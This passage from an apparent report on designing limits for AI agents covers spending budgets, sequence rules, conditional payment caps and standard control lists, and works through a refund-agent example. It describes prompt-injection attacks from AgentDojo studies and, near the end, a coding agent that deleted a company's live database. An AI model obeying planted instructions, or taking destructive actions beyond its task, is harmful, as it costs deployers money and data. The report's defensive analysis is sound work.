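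Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, define the envelope over traces instead of single actions. If T is the set of all traces an application could produce, the envelope is

E = { τ ∈ T : τ is permitted }

where each τ is the record of a whole run. This definition can cover harms that build up over several actions, but nobody can list every permitted trace. In practice a deployer has to find the few combinations that need a limit of their own.

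### Accumulation over time

In Kurady and colleagues' example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per order without approval, and company policy allows at most $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each one is within the cap, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The cap works as intended, but the company has nothing that adds up the orders.

A frequency limit would bound the total, but very loosely. With a $100 cap and 30 calls a minute, the agent could spend $4.3 million a day. To guarantee the $250 policy with these two limits alone, the company would have to allow only two orders a day, which would also stop the agent from buying 20 items at $5 each.

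A cumulative limit does better in both respects. The harness keeps the day's total, s, and permits an order of x dollars only if

x ≤ 100 and s + x ≤ 250

After two $90 purchases, it refuses a third but would still permit an order for $70.

The company also has to decide when the day starts. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can spend $250 at 23:55 and another $250 at 00:05. A total over the previous 24 hours prevents this. Kurady and colleagues add that a total is wrong if it misidentifies whose actions to count. If the policy limits spending per supplier but counts each account separately, the agent can spend three times the limit with a supplier that has three accounts.

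A correct limit can also be applied too early. In another of the paper's examples, an insurer's policy requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses over five years. An agent finds $210,000 of losses, so the account passes the check. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but the check isn't repeated, and the insurer issues an automatic quote to an account with $285,000 of losses. The insurer already has the right limit and only needs to apply it again just before the quote, whereas the purchasing company has to add a new one.

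### Accumulation across agents

A running total for each agent is not enough when two or more agents share a budget. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) states as a proposition that if each agent checks only its own spending, two of them can each make a spend that is valid from the same starting state and together exceed the budget. For example, with a budget of 10 and nothing spent, two agents can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. The same happens for any two amounts that each fit within the budget but together exceed it.

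Showing both agents the total doesn't solve the problem, because both can read "0 spent" before either pays. Heng describes two solutions that do work:

- With a *ledger*, one program holds the total, and it checks and records each spend as a single step. It approves the first 6 and refuses the second, leaving 4.
- With *split quotas*, each agent gets its own share, such as 5 each. Each agent's own check is then enough, because 5 + 5 cannot exceed 10. But neither agent can spend 6, even if the other spends nothing.

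Heng tested both on TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of AI agents. On one task, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a budget of 20 commands. Heng ran each arrangement five times.

| Arrangement | Runs over budget |
|---|---|
| The agents manage the budget themselves | 5 of 5 |
| The agents can also see the live count | 4 of 5 |
| A ledger refuses any command after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
| The executor may use 14 commands and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 |

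Showing the live count reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29 but didn't keep usage within the budget. The test used one model and very few runs, but the ordinary teams exceeded their budget by a wide margin, using about three times the allowed amount.

In an earlier version of the test, Heng's first guard made no difference because it counted entries in the task's own log, while the teams were issuing up to 67 shell commands that the log didn't include. Deployers should therefore confirm that their counter measures the quantity they want to limit.

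### A budget for losses that remain

Commands are easy to count because they are all alike, but purchases are harder to add up because a company can usually recover more from a cancelled order than from a signed contract of the same value. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose counting each action as the loss likely to remain after any recovery. A ledger adds up these losses across all agents and blocks any action that would take the total past the budget.

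The main test was a simulation without a language model. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often each could order. The median order was about $15,000. The company recovered 75% of an order's value on average and tolerated $250,000 of unrecovered loss over a trading day. For a twentieth of the day, a price alert made every agent 100 times as likely to place an order, which works out to about 125 proposed orders during the alert and 24 in the rest of the day.

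Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran this scenario 300 times with per-action checks alone. Every order passed, but the fleet's losses exceeded the company's tolerance in every run, averaging 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With the aggregate budget, losses stayed within the tolerance in every run and averaged about 0.48 of the tolerated amount.

The budget leaves about half the tolerance unused because the ledger charges 52% of each order's value, and 95% of orders lose less than that. The ledger is therefore full after about $480,000 of orders ($250,000 / 0.52). The average order loses only 25% of its value, so the expected loss is about $120,000, or 48% of the $250,000 tolerance.

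That safety margin blocks some routine orders. Under the budget, the agents placed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those during it. Once they had used up the budget, they could not place even routine orders until the next period. When the charges were halved, the agents used more of the tolerance, but 32% of runs exceeded it.

A deployer can recover some of this lost work. In a variant where one workflow went rogue, separate sub-budgets let another workflow complete 89% of its work, up from 48%. In another variant, an approver could release a limited number of extra actions once the budget was spent. This restored activity after the alert to 93% and added $75,000 of explicitly approved exposure.

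The 300 failures in 300 runs depend on the assumed fleet and burst sizes. With ten agents, the per-action checks kept losses within tolerance, but with 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times the tolerated amount. The simulation shows how the problem grows with fleet size, but not how often it occurs in real fleets. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler offer some evidence that agents react alike. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in data agents read, the same planted instruction led to the same external action in 84% of runs on average.

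The budget can fail unnoticed. When the price alert also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed every run within budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend setting charges too high rather than too low, because employees will notice blocked orders but may not notice an understated loss.

Equal quotas would work badly for this fleet. Each agent would get $5,000 of the budget, but a typical $15,000 order incurs $7,800 in charges, so most agents could not place even one. Quotas suit budgets that agents spend in small units, such as commands, while a ledger suits budgets they spend in large, irregular amounts. Stopping the fleet once losses reach the tolerated amount is a poor substitute for either. In the simulation, losses still reached 2.2 times that amount when they took as long to appear as the alert lasted.

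### Sequence

The order of actions can matter even when their number does not. The retailer's contact-details agent can leak a customer's home address by using its permitted lookup function to read the record and then its permitted reply function to email a stranger. If it sends the email before it reads the record, nothing leaks.

The retailer would do better to keep its earlier limit, which lets the agent email only the address on the record it has just read. Blocking all external email once the agent has read customer data would be the simplest limit, but it would stop the agent from working, because every request takes a lookup and then a reply. To enforce either limit, the harness has to track what the agent has read.

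*AgentLTL* (2026) includes rules on the order of two calls, on longer sequences and on how many times an agent makes a call. Its software checks the rules before each call and responds according to severity. At the most severe level it halts the run, and at a milder level it gives the agent a warning, which the agent can override by repeating the same call. A warning the agent can override may be acceptable for a step done in an inefficient order, but a deployer shouldn't use one to prevent leaks.

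Sequence rules depend heavily on good records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

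Kekatos and colleagues attribute the problem to the logs rather than the rules. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so "no transfer without approval" had the same effect as "no transfer". A deployer whose logs leave out approvals would get the same result. To use rules like these, a deployer needs to record who approved which action and when.

### Conditional limits

Sometimes the safe value on one dimension depends on another. Take the invoice agent, which makes 400 payments a month averaging $3,000. A cap of $5,000 without approval would let a fraudster who submits a false invoice collect $5,000 before anyone looks at it. A cap of zero would send all 400 invoices to an employee. The retailer could instead make the cap depend on both the recipient and the approval (the amounts are illustrative):

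| Supplier's bank account | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at least three times before | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| New or changed | $0 | $5,000 |

Under these limits, most routine invoices go through, and employees see only the large ones and the 40 or so with a new or changed account. But if one earlier payment were enough to exempt an account from approval, a fraudster could get a $20 invoice approved and then collect $5,000 without approval.

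A deployer can't always write the table in advance, because the right values may emerge only during the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to pay back whoever sent them money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include reading transactions and sending money, so an attacker who controlled the agent could send any amount to anyone. In the paper's system, a language model writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The policy requires the agent to read the transactions first, then lets it pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them.

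Tiffany and colleagues report that agents under such policies completed nearly as many benchmark tasks as unrestricted agents. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Lists of permitted tools ruled out about half as many attacks on Toolathlon. The test was strict, since an attack counted as ruled out only if an agent fully controlled by the attacker had no permitted way to carry it out. However, a vague request still produces a broad policy.

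Attackers can also try to satisfy the condition. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple check on whether a value, such as a payee, had appeared earlier in the run. An attacker who planted one line of text could evade the check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only values returned by the proper lookup stopped this attack without flagging more harmless runs. *ActGov* (2026) also accounts for where a call's parameters came from. The retailer should therefore take a supplier's bank account from its own database, never from the invoice.

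### Overlap

Limits can also combine to block too much. Suppose each of a deployer's ten rules wrongly blocks 3% of useful actions. If the mistakes are independent, the rules together block about 26% of useful actions (1 − 0.97¹⁰), though no single rule looks strict.

Rules that depend on each other can be worse. The retailer sends customers a code to confirm a change and might reasonably make it expire after ten minutes. It also holds doubtful edits until an employee arrives in the morning. If a customer requests a doubtful edit at night, the code expires before an employee can approve it, so the change never goes through. The retailer can fix this without loosening either rule much by recording that the code was valid when the customer entered it.

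*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how blocking grows as rules accumulate. The agents were language models acting in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. A language model wrote rules based on failed runs, such as one requiring the agent to pick out the thermometer before the object it was measuring. The software blocked 35% of actions with only a task's own rules, 45% with large sets of compatible rules, and 51% with sets whose rules overlapped in scope. With the overlapping sets, it blocked more than half the agent's actions in 37% of runs.

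These figures don't measure how much useful work a business would lose. Many of the rules were there to stop pointless repetition, so some of the blocked actions were worthless. The result is still a useful warning, because a deployer that checked only for contradictions would have found nothing wrong. The software combined the rules without any technical conflict, even in sets of about 33.

Zhao and colleagues test each rule by replaying it on recorded runs before using it. They reject a rule if it blocks more than 10% of the actions in successful runs, or more than 15% of the actions that changed something. In later tests, blocking by the rules that passed did harm in 6.5% of cases, compared with 23.1% for the rejected rules. But the combined sets that blocked so much were made up of rules that had already been verified individually, so a deployer should also replay the full set.

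It also helps to decide which rule applies when two conflict. *Agentao* (2026) applies fixed safety checks first, then restrictions for the particular task, then broader permissions. This order stops a general permission from overriding a specific ban, but it doesn't reduce unnecessary blocking. To reduce that, the agent needs a way to recover after a refusal. When Zhao and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken, the agents complied within two further attempts 88% of the time on a shopping benchmark but only 35% of the time in ScienceWorld. *MENTOR* (2026) goes further by calculating from earlier calls which values would be acceptable.

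### Separate or joint limits

A separate limit is easy to audit. To test a $100 cap, an auditor can submit one order for $100 and another for $101, and earlier orders don't affect the result. A shared daily total is harder to audit because the auditor has to know the total before each test, confirm that every agent reports to the same ledger, and find out what happens when two orders arrive at the same time. The company also has to decide whether orders continue if the ledger goes down. Letting them continue removes the daily limit, while stopping them means a single failure halts all purchasing.

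The computation takes little time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger reserved and confirmed a charge in 2.6 microseconds, though it ran in one machine's memory with no protection against crashes. Keeping complete records is harder. Kurady and colleagues point out that if a workflow deletes evidence instead of marking it as excluded, no later check can recover the correct total. Storage and delay also grow with the length of the trace.

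A deployer can enforce some joint limits without a central system. Luo and Leon-Garcia distinguish checks that need only the current call and a little local information, such as whether an earlier approval covers it, from checks that need history across several agents. For one agent, the rule about emailing only the customer whose record it has read is of the first kind. A deployer can use such rules fairly freely and keep shared ledgers for budgets that several agents draw on.

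Joint limits also require a correct model of the interaction, as the understated losses in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation illustrate. One alternative is to split the total risk without modeling interactions separately. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide an AI system's risk into parts for data, hardware and models that roughly add up to the whole, and absorb any interactions into those parts. They call this a first approximation. It is simpler, but it can't show when two parts that are acceptable separately are dangerous together.

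The better approach is to keep separate limits and add joint ones where needed. The separate limits then also contain the damage if a joint limit fails. With a $100 cap per order and at most ten orders an hour, an agent can spend at most $1,000 an hour while the ledger that enforces its daily spending limit is down.

### Finding the pairs that matter

The 13 dimensions listed earlier form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, too many to examine one by one. Most don't need a joint limit, and a deployer can find those that do by starting from possible harms.

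1. **List the outcomes the organisation will not accept.** The retailer might list two: a single error that affects more than 100 customers, and a stranger who receives a customer's details.
2. **Try to reach each outcome using only permitted actions.** Someone should try repeating an action, spreading it over several agents, changing the order, and changing the recipient or the approval. If none of these works, the outcome probably needs no joint limit.
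3. **Compare the worst case with the organisation's tolerance.** The retailer allows one record per edit. At 30 calls a minute, the agent could still edit 43,200 records a day, far more than 100.
4. **Look for two cases that a check treats alike but that need different answers.** A $90 order may be the day's first or its third. A check on the amount alone can't tell these apart, so it also needs the running total.
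5. **Replay all the limits together on records of successful work.** This can reveal combinations that block too much, such as the code that expires overnight.

The fourth step simplifies a procedure from Heng. It starts with the facts a check already uses, searches for two situations that can't be distinguished using those facts, adds the cheapest fact that separates them, and repeats until no such pair remains. Heng tried it on 200 simulated purchasing projects with about twelve available facts each. The chosen facts cost 28% as much as all of them, and the resulting checks made no errors. The lack of errors was guaranteed because the projects were small enough for a program to examine every situation. A real deployer would miss some cases. When Heng changed the rules but kept the old facts, the checks blocked 2,618 valid actions, so a deployer should repeat the search whenever its rules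 change.

Checking limits only in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one rule requires systems A and B to hold the same customer address, another requires the same of B and C, and a third requires A and C to differ. Any two of these rules can hold together, but not all three. Heng cites a theorem from database research that pairwise checks are sufficient only if the overlaps between rules form no loop. Working from outcomes and replaying the full set both help because neither assumes that only two limits interact.

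For the retailer, the procedure would probably produce three joint limits. To keep repeated edits from affecting more than 100 customers, the retailer could cap edits at 80 different customers a day (it expects about 50 requests) and have an employee check the log each evening. The second step would also reveal a possible data leak, because the agent can reply only to the email address on the account but can also change that address. A fraudster who gets the address changed can then ask for the rest of the record, so the agent should send replies to the old address for the first few days after a change. The third joint limit links the confirmation code to the time of approval. The retailer can keep separate limits for the other 75 pairs until it gives the agent a new tool.

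## Deriving limits for each use case or adopting a standard list

The retailer found its three joint limits by studying its own agent. A competitor with a nearly identical agent would have to repeat the work, and a small shop may not employ anyone who could do it. Both might prefer a standard list that specialists have written and that an auditor can check. People who favour deriving limits reply that whoever writes a general list doesn't know what a particular agent does or how much harm its mistakes do.

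### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies for version 1.5 of its framework, which it updated again in June. The framework's "four dimensions" are areas of governance rather than attributes of an action: assessing and bounding risks upfront, making people meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly. Most of the guidance on what to limit is in the first area, and the guidance on approval is in the second.

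IMDA separates an agent's action space (in IMDA's narrower sense) from its autonomy, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. For example, one coding agent may read any file without asking but can't change anything. Another may browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. The second agent has a larger action space but less autonomy.

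The deployer then assesses the use case against the earlier risk factors for impact and likelihood. IMDA doesn't match each factor to a limit, so the last column of this table is an illustration.

| Factor | What raises the risk | Dimensions it suggests limiting |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Errors are costly, as in financial transactions | Amount, approval |
| Sensitive data | The agent also remembers data between sessions | Data class, time |
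| External systems | The agent sends data out or reads untrusted content | Recipient, target |
| Scope of actions | It can write as well as read, or has many tools | Type of action, tool |
| Reversibility | An action triggers obligations, such as a contract | Reversibility, approval |
| Autonomy | The agent plans its own workflow | Approval |
| Task complexity | The task has many steps or needs careful judgement | Type of action, approval |
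| Outside supplier | The deployer can't see how the agent works | Target, data class |
| System complexity | Several agents interact and hand over tasks | Delegation, running total |

IMDA doesn't weight or score these factors. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that the Singapore framework lists types of harm, such as erroneous actions and data breaches, but doesn't sort systems into risk classes as the EU AI Act does. Deployers therefore can't look up a fixed set of limits by risk class, and two of them could work through the same factors and set different limits.

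The framework's case studies show how companies have filled this gap. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

- For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
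- For about 30%, such as faulty connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the fix.
- For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

This is a simple way to derive limits on independence, but the result depends on how someone describes the action. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although granting an access request usually means modifying someone's permissions. It also treats everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible, but if an agent gives the wrong person access, withdrawing it doesn't recover any files that person has already copied.

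The pharmaceutical company MSD started from a different factor, the outside supplier. It uses agents built into other companies' software and can't assume that anyone has tested them across platforms, so by default it restricts each agent to its supplier's own ecosystem. This limits which targets an agent can act on.

### From capabilities to controls

A deployer can save some of this work by starting from a catalogue of things agents can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The framework identifies three sources of risk: an agent's components, design and capabilities. It links each source to specific risks, and each risk to technical controls.

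Suppose the retailer's website agent can run code and its contact-details agent can't. Under this approach, the retailer would look up the risks of running code, apply the matching controls to the website agent, and skip them for the contact-details agent. If it later bought a third agent that ran code, it could reuse the entry.

The framework therefore combines a standard list with a choice that depends on the agent. But a capability alone doesn't determine how strict a limit should be. The same entry would apply to an agent that issues $5 vouchers and one that pays suppliers, because both can move money. The deployer still has to consider the amounts and the people affected.

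### The five steps of AI-GRACE

AI-GRACE, the method that Cuneo and colleagues propose, starts from what the organisation wants to achieve or prevent. It derives limits in five steps, shown here with one risk from their example of a fictional bank whose assistant helps clients pay bills.

1. **Select an objective, obligation or material risk, and state the required outcome.** The bank's risk is that a payment stalls and a retry sends it twice. The required outcome is that each approved payment goes out once.
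2. **Specify what to demonstrate before relying on the agent, what to constrain while it runs, and what evidence to keep.** The bank tests interrupted payments, blocks duplicates, and keeps a record that links each approval to the completed payment.
3. **Identify the technical capabilities and supporting services needed.** These include payment tests, a gate that works independently of the agent, and durable payment records.
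4. **Define acceptance criteria, scope, interfaces, dependencies, owners and the place of each capability in the architecture.** If the connection fails after a payment has gone through, the system has to check what happened instead of paying again. The gate sits between the agent and the payment service.
5. **Assess candidate implementations, and record gaps or justified alternatives.** The bank's existing payment service is sufficient, but nobody has yet demonstrated that it works with the assistant.

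In the last step, the bank gives each candidate one of four ratings: sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The fourth rating matters because a bank can easily confuse having a control with having tested it. A bank may have blocked duplicate payments for years without knowing whether the same software detects a duplicate that an agent has worded differently.

The five steps produce a list of capabilities the organisation must provide. Any limit on the agent comes from the second step, and what it restricts depends on the outcome chosen in the first. For example, an outcome about double payments leads to a limit on repeated actions, and one about leaks leads to limits on data and recipients. If nobody thinks of a risk, the method produces no limit for it.

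Cuneo and colleagues' method of deriving limits still includes a short standard list to make omissions less likely. The list has seven domains that serve as prompts: mission and value, AI behaviour and authority, safety and human impact, cybersecurity, privacy, operational resilience, and legal and policy duties.

The method also takes a lot of work. For one assistant, the fictional bank records six groups of objectives and obligations, seven risks and 15 capabilities. It then authorises engineering and testing, but not deployment. A second agent should take less time because the bank can reuse tests and controls whose conditions still apply, but Cuneo and colleagues don't allow the bank to carry over the authorisation.

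### What a common list offers

There are two main reasons to start from a common baseline. A small deployer may find even the first step of deriving its own limits difficult, and a regulator who visits 50 deployers can't easily compare 50 separate derivations.

NIST is working on a standard list for agents, based on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. It plans to publish overlays, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls and guidance that come from tailoring a baseline. Deployers could then use an overlay for agents instead of adapting the general catalogue themselves.

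No such overlay is available yet. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases after an update on 20 October 2026 that renamed the project. The only overlay with a published outline, a discussion draft from January 2026, covers predictive AI. The overlays are also meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they will probably be more useful for setting limits on access and data than on how much money an agent may pay out in a day.

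Financial firms already have a longer list, the Cyber Risk Institute's framework, which contains 230 control objectives. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as voluntary, scalable, and intended for community banks and credit unions as well as multinational banks. A firm first answers a questionnaire about its use of AI, which places it in one of four stages. Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists these as initial, minimal, evolving and embedded. A matrix then shows which objectives apply at the firm's stage.

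The list also makes audits easier. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes an accompanying reference guide with more than 400 pages of example evidence. An auditor can ask two banks for the same evidence under the same objective without first learning how each bank reasoned. A credit union with no AI specialist can at least see which questions it has not answered.

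But the stage describes the firm rather than the agent. A credit union whose only AI system is an agent that pays refunds might call its use of AI "minimal", even though that agent moves money. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* warns that the questionnaire is subjective and that a firm that underestimates its stage can miss essential controls. It recommends leaning towards the more mature stage. That is sensible, but it gives a small firm more objectives to meet, and the stages exist partly to spare small firms unnecessary work.

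Cuneo and colleagues add that the Cyber Risk Institute itself says the framework covers the whole enterprise and is not a prescription for an individual use case. A firm could satisfy an objective such as "restrict the size of automated payments" (an invented example) with a cap of $100 or $10,000. An auditor can confirm that a cap exists, but needs to know about the deployment to judge whether the amount is right.

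Standard definitions can also fit a use case poorly. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 define an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review explains that actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, and so aren't the primary cause of such an incident. Organisations that train agents can use this definition to compare how often agents depart from their instructions unprompted. But a retailer that used it to count failures would leave out a case where a fraudster obtained $5,000 by hiding instructions in an email.

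### Controls without a prescription

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, falls between these two approaches. It lists possible controls for each way that a system can fail but doesn't prescribe any, because the right choice depends on how likely and how severe the harm is in a given deployment. A deployer might reasonably tolerate frequent failures where the harm is minor, but need several controls against the same failure where the harm would be severe. Controls also differ in cost and difficulty, which the deployer is better placed to weigh.

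The report does become more specific about agents that deal with unknown parties on the open internet. One option is to lock down what the agent can do. For this setting, it suggests:

- limiting tools and actions so that the agent can't cause consequential harm
- giving it narrow goals and standard procedures
- grounding its answers in approved documents
- using fixed formats when agents pass information to each other
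- preventing data leaks
- having testers attack the agent from outside and try to break out of its restrictions from inside

This comes close to a standard list, and the report names refund disputes among the tasks it suits. A locked-down refund agent can apply the returns policy, but it isn't flexible enough to work out a fair solution for a customer whose wedding gift arrived a day late. The Gradient Institute consulted companies and found that it isn't yet clear what viable uses exist for flexible, highly autonomous customer-facing agents. So for now a retailer probably loses little by locking down its refund agent, though this may change as agents improve.

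### A worked case: the refund agent

Suppose the retailer wants an agent to handle refunds (the case and its figures are invented). The agent receives 500 requests a day, nearly all valid and averaging $40, so it pays out about $20,000 a day. Another five requests a day are for more than $100. The agent can look up orders, pay refunds to any card, send emails and close customer accounts.

The retailer identifies four risks and estimates the loss from each over a 30-day month.

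The agent overpays 30 times a month. In 27 cases it miscalculates a partial refund and pays about $20 too much. In the other three it misplaces a decimal point and pays about $2,000 too much. The total is $6,540 a month.

**Repeated claims by one customer.** Each month, 20 dishonest customers make 15 claims of $60 each, for a total of $18,000.

Four times a month, the agent emails a customer's order details to someone else. At $500 per incident, this costs $2,000 a month.

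**Accounts closed in error.** This happens once every two months and costs $300, or $150 a month.

For each risk, the retailer looks for the dimension that would reduce it most without blocking much valid work. A cap on the amount stops large refunds caused by misplaced decimal points. For repeated claims, the retailer can limit the running total for each customer. A cap on the amount wouldn't stop these claims because $60 is an ordinary refund, and approval wouldn't help much because each claim looks plausible by itself.

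To prevent leaks, it is better for the retailer to restrict its emails to a fixed recipient than to leave out order details, because without those details customers might not know which order a refund was for. Account closure is the easiest action to limit, because no refund requires it.

| Risk | Loss a month | Dimension | Limit | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | $6,540 | Amount | At most $100, and never more than the order's price | $540 |
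| Repeated claims by one customer | $18,000 | Running total | At most $150 per customer in 30 days | $2,400 |
| Data sent to the wrong person | $2,000 | Recipient | Emails only to the address on the order, and refunds only to the original card | About $0 |
| Accounts closed in error | $150 | Type of action | No account closure | $0 |

The limits reduce the expected loss by $23,750 a month, from $26,690 to $2,940. They also send some valid requests to an employee each month: 150 for more than $100, perhaps 100 from honest customers who have reached their total, and 75 where the original card no longer works. At $2 each, these 325 requests cost the retailer $650 a month.

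#### The daily total

The retailer also needs to plan for many customers exploiting the same flaw in one day. Suppose someone finds wording that makes the agent accept any claim and posts it online. If 500 customers each use it once to claim $100, the retailer loses $50,000, even though every refund is within the $100 cap and every customer is within the $150 total. Limiting all refunds to $25,000 in any 24 hours halves the loss. If the post spreads and leads to 2,000 such claims in a day, the $100 cap would allow $200,000 in refunds, but the daily limit would still allow only $25,000.

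On ordinary days, the daily total hardly ever matters. If individual refunds have a standard deviation of $30 and customers claim independently, the standard deviation of the day's total is about

√(500 × (40² + 30²)) ≈ $1,118

The $25,000 limit is $5,000 above the average, which is more than four standard deviations. Refunds will therefore reach it only when many customers claim for the same reason.

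But that reason may be a good one. Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty and the agent receives 900 valid claims averaging $40, or $36,000 in all. It pays the first 625 and leaves the other 275 for an employee, who needs more than nine hours to review them at two minutes each, so many customers wait until the next day. If the retailer has three such days a year, it reviews 825 extra claims at a cost of $1,650. The daily total saves $25,000 on a day of fraud like the one above, so it is worth having if such fraud happens more than about once in 15 years. Counting customers' annoyance at the delay could shorten that period considerably.

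The retailer could reduce the delay by letting a manager raise the total for one day after confirming that the kettles are faulty. The agent should then apply the higher total only to orders for that kettle. Otherwise the manager's decision could also allow more fraudulent claims on other products.

#### What the retailer leaves unlimited

The retailer should also record the dimensions it decides not to limit, with its reasons.

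| Dimension | Why the retailer sets no separate limit |
|---|---|
| Approval of every refund | Reviewing all 500 would take too much staff time and still miss many errors |
| Frequency | The daily total already bounds the loss, and a cap on calls would delay valid claims |
| Data class | The agent needs the order and the customer's details to assess a claim |
| Target | With account closure gone, its tools reach only orders, refunds and email |
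| Blast radius | Each refund concerns one order, and no tool changes orders in bulk |
| Reversibility | Refunds are hard to recover, but paying them is the agent's job |
| Time | Customers write at all hours |
| Delegation | The agent has no way to hand tasks to other agents |

Some of these reasons are judgements about cost, while others are facts about the agent's tools that could change. If a developer adds a tool that refunds whole batches of orders, the entry for blast radius becomes wrong, and the record shows which decision to reopen. Without the record, a later reader couldn't tell whether the retailer had considered blast radius or forgotten it.

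### What the lists would have changed

The Gradient Institute's controls for a locked-down agent would have led the retailer to remove account closure from its refund agent and protect customers' data. But they don't include a running total for each customer, which accounts for $15,600 of the $23,750 saved each month. The institute says its selection isn't exhaustive. It also recommends hard limits on the rate of actions and on cumulative use of resources for general-purpose agents, but a retailer with a simple refund agent might not read that section.

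No standard list could have supplied the amounts, either. A $25,000 daily limit on refunds is reasonable only because this retailer normally refunds $20,000 a day. For a shop that normally refunds $500 a day, the same limit would allow 50 times the usual amount.

On the other hand, in its own analysis the retailer overlooked biased or unfair actions, a type of harm that IMDA lists. The agent might refuse valid claims more often when customers write in poor English. None of the retailer's limits would prevent this, because they restrict only the refunds the agent pays. The retailer could have an employee confirm each refusal, which would cost $600 a month if the agent refuses ten claims a day. It could also compare refusal rates between groups of customers before deployment, as Cuneo and colleagues' bank would.

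The Gradient Institute also points out that a growing share of requests to businesses comes from AI agents acting for consumers. The retailer estimated 500 requests a day on the assumption that people write them. Someone who wouldn't spend ten minutes claiming $8 may let an agent do it, so valid claims could rise even if products are no more faulty than before. The retailer may then need a higher limit on the daily total.

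### Evidence for either approach

There seems to be no published comparison showing that derived limits prevent more harm than limits from a standard list, or the reverse. The only support for AI-GRACE is its fictional bank, and the refund agent's losses and savings are also based on invented figures.

The Singapore case studies describe real companies but offer little evidence on this question. Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, which suggests that a company can sort its agent's work into tiers without great difficulty. The case study doesn't give error rates for the three tiers or compare the tiers with what a standard list would have required. Companies are also unlikely to submit their failures as case studies for a government framework.

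The evidence for standard lists is mostly about their coverage. One framework has 230 objectives and 400 pages of examples, but these counts don't measure whether firms using it lose less money or leak less data. Simons and Broniatowski's study of a simulated lender gives some reason to doubt that standards reduce such harm, but it tested NIST's general framework, not a detailed list of controls.

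Without better evidence, deriving limits seems better for setting the maximum refund or daily total, because these depend on the deployer's own business, while a list seems better for catching risks that one team forgets. A deployer with enough staff should therefore derive its limits and then check them against a list such as IMDA's types of harm. A small shop could start with the controls for a locked-down agent and calculate a maximum daily total from its past refunds, which takes a spreadsheet but no specialist knowledge of AI.

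Cuneo and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which some teams would use AI-GRACE and others their organisation's established practice on matched deployments. Independent reviewers would look for missed requirements and measure the effort involved. A justified decision to narrow or reject a deployment would count as a useful outcome. Such a study should also count the valid actions that each set of limits blocks. Otherwise the stricter set would tend to score better, even if it stopped the refund agent from paying refunds.

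## Whether risks can be foreseen and when limits should change

Deployers usually set limits before the agent has done any real work, whether they derive those limits or take them from a list. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of what an assessment at that stage can catch. In two of them, people believed a limit was in place when it wasn't.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The deletion took nine seconds and made the backups unavailable.

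In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent used an access token he had created only for managing web domains. He did not know that the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's service. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, which misdates the incident to May, reports that Crane attributed it to blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

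Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the token had the widest access available but says that narrower tokens existed, whereas Crane says that Railway offered no way to narrow a token. They may disagree partly because they mean different kinds of limits. Railway's narrower tokens restrict access to one workspace, project or environment. Crane also wanted to limit which operations a token allowed, and a token restricted to the live project might still have been able to delete its database.

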